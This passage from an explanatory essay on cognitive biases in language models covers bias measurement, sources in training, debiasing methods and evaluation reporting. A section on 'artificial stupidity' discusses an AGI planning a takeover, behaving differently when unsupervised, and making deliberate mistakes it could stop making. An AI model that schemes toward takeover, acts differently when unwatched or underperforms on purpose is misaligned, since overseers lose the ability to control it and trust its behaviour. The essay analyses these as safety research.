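Other human biases are weak or absent. In *The Bias is in the Details*, only 10% to 13% of answers showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests, but warns that this does not necessarily mean that they reason better.

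In Malberg and colleagues' survey, models tended to show the reverse of two human biases. People tend to stick with current arrangements, but 18 of the 20 models leaned towards change, with an average score of −0.42. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen (the disposition effect), but all 20 models leaned the other way, with an average of −0.69. These models would pass a test that checked only for the human bias, although the same kind of irrelevant difference still changed their answers.

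Kraishan reports many more reversals. All seven models he tested showed the opposite of the human pattern for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (investing more in a failing project because of what one has already spent). Because he used only five items for each bias, he considers only the framing reversal reliable. Yet his items came from the same benchmark on which the earlier models had mostly made human-like errors.

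| Bias | Average score, Malberg and colleagues | Average score, Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.16 |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.34 |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.59 |
| Confirmation bias | +0.15 | −0.14 |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Kraishan suggests that preference training may have pushed newer models past neutrality, and he lists other differences between the studies, such as how often each sampled its answers. A sign error could also explain the result. Both printed formulas multiply the difference between two answers by a number k, which is 1 or −1 depending on the item. In its usual form, Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the answer to the version that contains the bias from the answer to the neutral version. Kraishan's formula subtracts the neutral answer from the other one. If he kept the benchmark's values of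 k, every score calculated this way would have the wrong sign.

The error may not affect the anchoring results. Malberg and colleagues' general formula can measure how far each answer lies from a reference point, and the two formulas agree in sign when that point is above both answers, as with a high anchor. Kraishan states that a positive score always means a bias in the human direction, so he may have adjusted k. He released his code, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, the reversals are weak evidence that newer models no longer show human biases.

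A change of framing moved the average answer by about a third of the scale, whichever direction it moved, so evaluators have reason to test current models for framing effects.

### Errors with no human counterpart

Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no". If a user asked whether she should report a friend, and then whether she should keep quiet about him, such a model could say no both times, contradicting itself. The people in the study showed no such tendency.

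In a second example, Bini and colleagues told the models the exact formula behind the data in a forecasting task, and the large models' short-term forecasts became more biased. The same information had made no difference to people. The fall in Jev's sentences at the lowest dice totals may be another example.

Nobody knows how often AI systems make errors that don't match a known human bias, because nearly all the surveys began with a list of human biases. A survey of that kind would have missed GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers.

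### Whether longer reasoning removes the shared biases

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If a chain of thought works like deliberation, a model that writes a longer one should be less biased. Kraishan tested this by comparing reasoning models with versions that answered at once. Across the four families, the size of the bias was on average 0.03 higher with reasoning (95% interval −0.01 to 0.07), so there was no sign of a benefit. This comparison uses only the size of the shifts, so a mistake about their direction would not affect it.

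He also asked for different amounts of thinking and counted the tokens the models wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an average of 437 tokens when allowed 1,024, and only 620 when allowed 8,192. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 at every setting above zero, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment therefore covers a fairly narrow range of thinking lengths. Within that range, no model's biases became reliably smaller as it wrote more.

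*The Bias is in the Details* is more favourable to reasoning models, finding that they resist framing better than other models of similar size. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, gave biased answers to 18% of the framing questions, against 40% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B. The paper reports no comparable gain for other biases, but its scores for these two models show one for representativeness, with 41% biased answers from QwQ-32B against 60% from Qwen2.5-32B. The difference for anchoring was smaller, at 22% against 28%. The two studies' results differ on framing, but both give little reason to expect much less anchoring from a reasoning model.

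There is still little evidence about models released in 2026. Jhang found small anchoring effects in GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but none of the large surveys covers models of that generation.

### Three explanations of a shared error

When a model and a person make the same mistake, the model may have copied it from human text, or both may be working under a similar constraint. Both may also have found a sensible response to the same problem, which the test counts as a mistake.

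Copying fits the results on belief bias well, since a model that learned from human arguments could pick up which ones people find convincing. It could also explain reversed biases, because text contains people's advice as well as records of their choices. A model that copied investors' choices would sell its winners as they do, but much of what people write about investing is advice to cut losses, and a model could learn that instead. However, if copying can produce either a bias or its opposite, neither result can test the explanation unless researchers examine the training text.

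Wu and colleagues favour explaining these biases by a constraint that people and models share. They argue that both process material in sequence, and suggest that biases may be the best possible response to this. One of their reasons is that prompts and other remedies reduce biases but never eliminate them. This does not favour a constraint over copying, because a habit copied from billions of sentences could be just as persistent. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring scores also ranged from −0.05 to 0.67 in models that all process text in sequence. A shared constraint may contribute to anchoring, but something else must account for most of that variation.

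If a shortage of computation, which is a different constraint, caused anchoring, a chain of thought should reduce it. Kraishan found that anchoring persisted as models wrote more, which is modest evidence against that explanation.

Belief bias shows how the third explanation could work. Suppose the arguments a reader meets have true premises, half of them are valid, and half of the invalid ones have true conclusions. A valid argument from true premises always has a true conclusion. By Bayes' rule, a true conclusion then raises the probability that the argument is valid from 1/2 to 2/3, and a false one lowers it to zero. Considering whether the conclusion is plausible therefore helps a reader who finds the logic hard to follow. Psychologists deliberately write test problems in which plausibility doesn't indicate validity, so a habit that works elsewhere produces errors.

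### Are the models independent witnesses?

Dasgupta and colleagues and Thorstad take the agreement between people and machines as support for the third explanation. Brains and language models have very different architectures. If both come to handle a problem in the same way, the method probably suits the problem, much as similar eyes in unrelated animals suggest that such eyes work well.

Finding the same habit in people and language models strengthens the case that the habit is sensible only if they acquired it separately, and language models learned from text that people wrote. Suppose that a learner adopts a habit with a probability of 0.8 if it is sensible and 0.2 if it is not. Finding the habit in people then multiplies the odds that it is sensible by 4. Finding it in language models too would raise that factor to 16 if they had acquired it independently, but if they copied it from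 people, the factor stays at 4.

The objection also applies between models. Developers train different models on overlapping collections of text, and sometimes on one another's output. Kraishan notes that several of his results had the same sign in all seven models, and he thinks chance in the choice of items would not produce that agreement. Shared training text could, so the agreement may be little stronger as evidence than a result from one model.

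Agreement between truly independent systems would be stronger evidence, but a shared constraint would explain it as well as a sensible response would. The restaurant example at least rules out copying, because a program that learned by trial and error could acquire that bias without reading any human text, and the structure of the problem is a convincing explanation in that case.

The framing effect in the disease problem is a hard case for anyone who argues that shared errors are sensible, because only the wording differs. A defender could say that the speaker's wording hints at which option she favours, but the choice is about the patients' lives, not her opinion. Thorstad, who accepts this bias as genuine, calls his general attitude "anti-Panglossian", after Voltaire's Doctor Pangloss, who believed that all is for the best. A defender of bounded rationality should be willing to admit a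 bias when the evidence for it is good and the behaviour is undesirable.

Experiments can separate the three explanations, because each predicts a different response to the same change.

| Explanation | Train on text without the error | Relieve the constraint | Make the habit useless and tell the model so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | The error shrinks | Little change | The error may persist |
| Shared constraint | The error persists | The error shrinks | The error persists |
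| Sensible response | The error persists if the habit still pays in training | Little change, unless the habit was a way to cope with the constraint | The error shrinks |

### The stage of training at which biases arise

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) provide the most direct evidence about training in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instructions with good responses. Models trained on the same set should have similar biases if the instructions cause them, whereas models with the same base should if the cause is pretraining, the earlier training on ordinary text. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, because chance in training also affects the scores, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

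Models' biases were more alike when they shared a base model than when they shared an instruction set. Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured the distances between points. Models with different pretraining were about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For instruction sets, the difference was about 4%. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same pattern. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that later training only modifies them. A 12% difference supports that ranking but leaves much of the variation between models unexplained.

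Their scores for the base models complicate the conclusion. Before instruction training, both models showed almost no belief bias. Afterwards, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50 on valid arguments. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that later training brings out. Alternatively, base models may follow such questions too poorly to show any consistent tendency. Either way, an evaluator who tested only the base models would have missed the problem.

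Other biases seem to come from later training. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and traced both the omission bias and the leaning towards "no" mainly to that stage. Itzhak and others had earlier found that instruction training and preference training can strengthen biases or introduce new ones. There is no reason to expect every bias to have the same source. A habit common in ordinary prose could come from pretraining, while one that makes an assistant sound cautious more likely comes from raters who reward caution.

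Tracing a bias to pretraining also does not identify its cause, because OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, and both differences count as "pretraining" in the comparison. It is equally possible that the bias was copied from the text or that it results from a constraint of the architecture. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models with the same architecture on different text, for instance with and without passages in which an irrelevant number precedes an estimate, and then give both the same later training.

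Jev's developer could run a small version of that experiment. She could first test Jev at each saved stage of its training, using the same case files and dice totals. If the dice affected its answers only after a late stage, she could look for the cause in that stage's examples and train a copy without the suspect ones. If the effect was there from the start, she could train two small models, one on court files in which higher numbers, such as docket numbers, went with longer sentences, and one on files in which they did not. If only the first model showed the effect, that would suggest the text was the cause. An equal effect in both would suggest that it came from how the system processes numbers.

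## Correcting, accepting or keeping a bias

Once Jev's developer has confirmed that the dice change its sentences, she can correct the effect, accept it or, if the use requires it, keep it. A correction is worth making when

p × h > c + q × g.

Here p is the share of cases that the bias makes worse, and h is the average harm in those cases. The correction costs c per case and makes a share q of cases worse, with an average harm of g. For Jev the choice is easy, because a filter that deletes the line about the dice costs almost nothing and should make few cases worse. Most corrections cost more and cause new errors that developers can easily overlook.

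### Running the question in every order

Position bias has the most exact remedy. A program can put the options in every possible order, run the model on each order and average the probabilities for each option. The result can't depend on the order the user listed them in, because the average covers every order. Two options need 2 runs, five need 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, and ten need more than 3.6 million.

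With many options, the program can average over k randomly chosen orders instead. Wu and colleagues show that the typical error is then at most about 0.5/√k, so an error of 0.01 takes up to 2,500 runs (they write about 10,000, but their formula gives 2,500). With five options, running all 120 orders takes fewer runs and gives the exact average, so at this precision sampling saves runs only with seven or more options. The 0.5 is a worst case, in which the model gives an answer a probability of 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest. If its probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1 between orders, 100 runs are enough for the same error.

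Wu and colleagues conclude that exact correction is impractical for long lists. That is true of averaging, but a program could instead sort the options alphabetically before the model receives them. The model would then get the same input whatever order the user chose, so one run would be enough. However, if the model favours whatever comes first, an applicant called Adams would still have an advantage over one called Young. A compromise for five options is to sort them and then run the model on five rotations of the list, so that each option occupies each position once. This cancels any fixed advantage of position, but not effects that depend on which options are adjacent.

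### Votes, warnings and further training

Developers can't remove the effect of an irrelevant number by averaging over different orders, so they try other remedies. Wu and colleagues list three that can reduce biases: using a chain of thought, asking the model to criticise its own answer, and taking the most common of several answers.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make a bias worse. Suppose an irrelevant number leads a model to the wrong one of two options in 60% of runs. A majority vote over 25 runs will then be wrong about 85% of the time, because voting removes the random variation that was producing many of the right answers.

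Longer reasoning has had mixed results in reducing bias, and Kraishan found no reduction. Adding information to the prompt can make bias worse, as it did for overattribution in *The Bias is in the Details* and in Bini and colleagues' forecasting task.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested warnings more broadly. They sorted biases into four families with eleven categories, chose one existing set of test questions for each family, and tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on them with and without a debiasing instruction.

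| Family | Categories in the taxonomy | What the test measured | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Base rates, anchoring, sunk costs, status quo | Whether added material moved a manager's answer | Accuracy −4.4 points |
| Information processing | Availability, framing, familiarity, misjudged randomness | Whether order decided which of two answers won | Accuracy −1.1 points |
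| Social | Confirmation bias, overconfidence | Whether stereotypes filled gaps in a story | Accuracy +5.9 points |
| Response | Habits of answering, such as agreeing or flattering | Whether the model favoured the first option | Position independence +40.5 points |

The tests match the taxonomy poorly. For example, the social test measures stereotyping, which is neither confirmation bias nor overconfidence. The results therefore apply to the four tests used rather than to four kinds of bias in general.

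For the judgment questions, the warning was an instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts. With it, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% on framing but fell from 42.8% to 21.8% on hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Huang and colleagues suggest that the warning interfered with valid heuristics. The scoring could also explain the drop. An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the version without the biasing material. If that version had no warning, the warning could lower the score by changing the model's answers in general, even if the biasing material had no more influence than before. A fair test would add the warning to both versions.

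The large gain on response biases is also uncertain. In the printed example, the version with the instruction also shuffles the options, so shuffling may explain part of the gain. The scale gives a perfect score to a model that picks the first option half the time, but chance on these questions is 36.8%, so a model with no position bias would score only about 0.74 out of 1.

A developer can also train the bias out, though later training sometimes adds biases. She could train Jev on pairs of case files that differ only in an irrelevant number and have the same sentence. But Jev might learn to ignore numbers in general, so she would have to repeat the positive control with earlier convictions. Safety training may have had a similar side effect on the models in *CogBias*, which showed almost no stereotyping but often refused to answer ambiguous questions when the right answer was that nobody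 could tell. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training caused both, though they did not test this.

### Changing the model's internal state

Activation steering changes a model's internal state while it runs and leaves its weights alone. Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that mentioned the same shortcut, one encouraging the model to trust it and the other discouraging it. They recorded the list of numbers that a layer produced for each prompt and averaged the difference between the two. This gave a direction v, which they subtracted from the layer's state h during later runs:

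h′ = h − αv.

The number α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32% in the Llama and Qwen models.

Steering Qwen against judgment biases lowered its average accuracy on 25 other benchmarks by 19 points, and its score on a medical exam by 50.5 points. Llama's average accuracy fell by less than one point, but Huang and colleagues measured this at a steering strength of 0.1, which lowered its bias score by only 0.05 to 0.09, from about 0.5. Its large reductions in bias required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. The best trade-off was for Qwen's social and response biases, where a strength of 0.1 lowered the bias score by about 0.15 and accuracy by about one point at most.

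It is also doubtful that the method targets bias. When Huang and colleagues subtracted random directions of the same size, the results did not differ significantly from those of the learned directions in any of eight comparisons, and the random directions did slightly better in three. The learned directions did slightly better on average, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that those directions capture something about bias. They also offer a simpler explanation, that any strong enough disturbance lowers the score.

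In an early trial, a strength of 0.5 reduced accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to 6.7%. A model this impaired may ignore an anchor because it is no longer responding to the question. Evaluators should therefore measure accuracy at the same setting that reduced the bias, and compare the result with the effect of a random disturbance.

### When to accept the error

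Suppose a travel site uses a model to choose between two photographs, and position bias spoils 2% of its choices. If each spoiled choice costs 50 cents, the bias costs an average of one cent per choice. If running the model with the photographs in both orders costs an extra three cents, the site should accept the bias. If each spoiled choice cost $50, the bias would cost an average of $1 per choice, and the second run would be well worth paying for.

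This calculation isn't enough when one party pays for the correction and another suffers the error. For example, an employer might save three cents per application by using a model that rejects some applicants because their files came second. A harm that is small on average may also fall on the same people every time, such as applicants whose names come late in the alphabet.

Accepting a bias is easier to justify when it helps. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) describes a spam filter by Taniguchi and colleagues with two human biases built in. Given "if A then B", symmetry is the habit of inferring "if B then A", and mutual exclusion is the habit of inferring "if not A then not B". Both inferences are logically invalid, but the filter did better than leading alternatives when its training data were scarce and unbalanced. This advantage may disappear once data are plentiful, so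 a developer who accepts a bias for this reason should record how much data the system had.

### Systems that need human errors

A psychologist who uses a model in place of human participants should keep its human-like errors. Other systems need only predict such errors. An AI mathematics tutor should predict that many pupils will say the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, but its own answer should be the correct one, 5 cents. An evaluator can test the two abilities separately by comparing the tutor's predictions with pupils' answers and its own answers with the correct ones.

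Gulati and colleagues want AI systems to "model, understand and possibly replicate" human biases. From about 200 named biases they chose 20, covering how people receive information, interpret it, assign value, remember and decide. They propose research in three areas: how people's biases affect their dealings with machines, whether biases could help machines learn from less data, and how to model biases mathematically. For instance, a system might detect that an irrelevant price is anchoring a buyer and show her other prices.

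The same knowledge can be used to manipulate people. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that casinos, addictive apps, advertisers and election campaigns have exploited biases, and they want to move from manipulation to collaboration. But some of their own questions come close to manipulation, such as whether systems could place decoys (inferior options that make another look better), frame explanations to make them "more trustworthy", or use false memories to improve a user's experience. A developer can test a new framing by giving users both good and bad advice. The framing helps users if they follow the good advice more often and the bad advice less often. If they follow both more often, it has only made them easier to persuade.

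Users might also copy a system's errors. Gulati and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who watched a video of robots behaving altruistically became more likely to behave altruistically themselves. Altruism is not an error, so this is only indirect evidence, but a clerk who sees hundreds of anchored estimates could plausibly adopt them. The clerk's decisions may then become training data for the next system. Gulati and colleagues warn that systems trained on legal or admissions decisions can learn the gambler's fallacy from them. A developer who keeps a bias for simulation should therefore label the output as simulated and exclude it from advice and training records.

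### Human-like limits as a safety measure

Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose keeping human limits for a different reason. They fear that people could lose control of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, if it were far more capable than they are. *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020) summarises their position as treating human performance as an upper bound for AI.

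They would limit storage to well under 10 gigabytes, since the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up about 12. Short-term memory would hold only two or three pointers to stored items. They would also slow decisions according to Hick's law, under which the time people take to choose rises linearly with the entropy of the options. Sixteen equally likely options have an entropy of 4 bits and two have 1 bit, so the part of the delay that depends on entropy would be four times as long with sixteen options.

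They also list 14 human biases that might make such a system safer. The planning fallacy would prevent it from successfully planning a takeover, and status quo bias would make inaction attractive. The spotlight effect, which leads people to overestimate how many others are watching them, would make it behave similarly with and without supervision.

Most of these biases could also do harm. A system with the planning fallacy might fail at a takeover, but it might also be more willing to try because it underestimates the difficulty. Confirmation bias would protect a mistaken belief as well as it would a belief that helping people is good. Omission bias could stop a system from attacking anyone, but also from raising an alarm. Trazzi and Yampolskiy themselves warn that some of the biases can lead to irrational behaviour and require caution.

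Trazzi and Yampolskiy concede that it may be impossible to build general intelligence under their hardware limits. Llama-3.3-70B, which few people would call an AGI, takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, 14 times their maximum. They also assume that the first AGI will imitate the brain with neural networks, and say that their design cannot be extended to a safe superintelligence. Limits on each machine also wouldn't prevent someone from running thousands of machines together.

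A developer would also have to make sure that the system could not override the limit. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe video-game characters that deliberately miss their first shot so that the player learns where the attack is coming from. Alan Turing imagined a machine that would get sums wrong on purpose to pass for a person. In both cases, the system is still able to perform the task correctly. Deliberate mistakes may be enough for a game or a simulation, but they provide no safety if the system can stop making them.

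### What official documents mean by "human cognitive bias"

A developer who reports that Jev has a "human cognitive bias" may confuse readers who know the official guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides AI bias into systemic, statistical and human bias in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). Human bias there means errors in the thinking of people who design, build, use or make decisions with AI, including anchoring, availability and confirmation bias. Jev's dice effect would be statistical bias, which includes systematic inaccuracy in a system, while a judge who anchored on Jev's answer would show human bias.

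The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use the phrase in much the same way. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) refers to "human cognitive bias held by stakeholders" and treats it as one source of unwanted bias in AI systems, alongside data and engineering decisions. The British standards body still lists the report as current, CEN/CLC (2023) adopted it for Europe, and Singapore Standards eShop (2026) sells a national edition.

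Both documents also allow for useful bias. Schwartz and colleagues call some AI bias purposeful and beneficial, such as a shopping system that models customers' implicit preferences, and ISO/IEC distinguishes desired from unwanted bias. Neither document uses "human cognitive bias" to cover a machine's own human-like errors. An evaluator should therefore describe such an error as, for example, "an anchoring effect in the system's output" and report the biases of the system's builders and users separately. Schwartz and colleagues warn that people can't control their biases just by being aware of them, which is another reason for the evaluator to set her standard in advance.

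### What an evaluation report should record

Suppose a school wants to use a language model to pick the better of two exam answers. Huang and colleagues tested models on a similar task, showing each one 100 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. They counted a pair as order-biased if the model chose whichever answer came first both times, and reported rates of 30% for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. A grader that guessed at random each time would score 25% on this measure, so a report should also include how often the model chose the second answer both times.

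The table shows what the school's evaluator might record, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Chooses the better of two exam answers; students bear the errors |
| System | Exact model version, full prompt, thinking setting and test date |
| Standard, fixed in advance | The same answer wins in both orders, and it is the one that expert graders prefer |
| Material | 400 new pairs on which the experts agreed, each run once in both orders |
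| Positive control | 50 more pairs with one answer deliberately spoiled; the intact answer won in both orders in 49 |
| Order effect | Order decided 100 pairs, or 25% (95% interval 21% to 29%); the first position won 84 of these and the second 16 |
| Accuracy | 78.5% with one order; 88% on the 300 pairs where both orders agreed |
| Cause | Unknown; no claim that the system grades as a person does |
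| Response | Correct: run both orders and send disagreements to a teacher |
| Not tested | Whether longer answers win too often |
| Retest | After any change to the model, the prompt or the type of exam |

Random variation alone would have split the 100 order-dependent pairs about evenly, so the 84 to 16 split is good evidence that the model favours the first position. Running both orders doesn't make the model a better judge of those pairs. If the school settled those pairs by tossing a coin, it would treat both students equally, but overall accuracy would stay at 78.5% on average. Accuracy improves only if someone with better judgement decides them. If teachers get 90 of the 100 right, the total rises from 314 correct decisions to 354.

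If each run costs one cent and each teacher's decision costs $2, the 400 extra runs and 100 decisions cost $204. That is $5.10 for each of the 40 errors prevented, which the school should pay when a student's grade is at stake. A company using the same model to choose between advertising slogans might reasonably accept the errors. A psychologist simulating hurried human graders would first test some real ones on the same pairs, and would keep the model's order effect if the graders' was about as strong.
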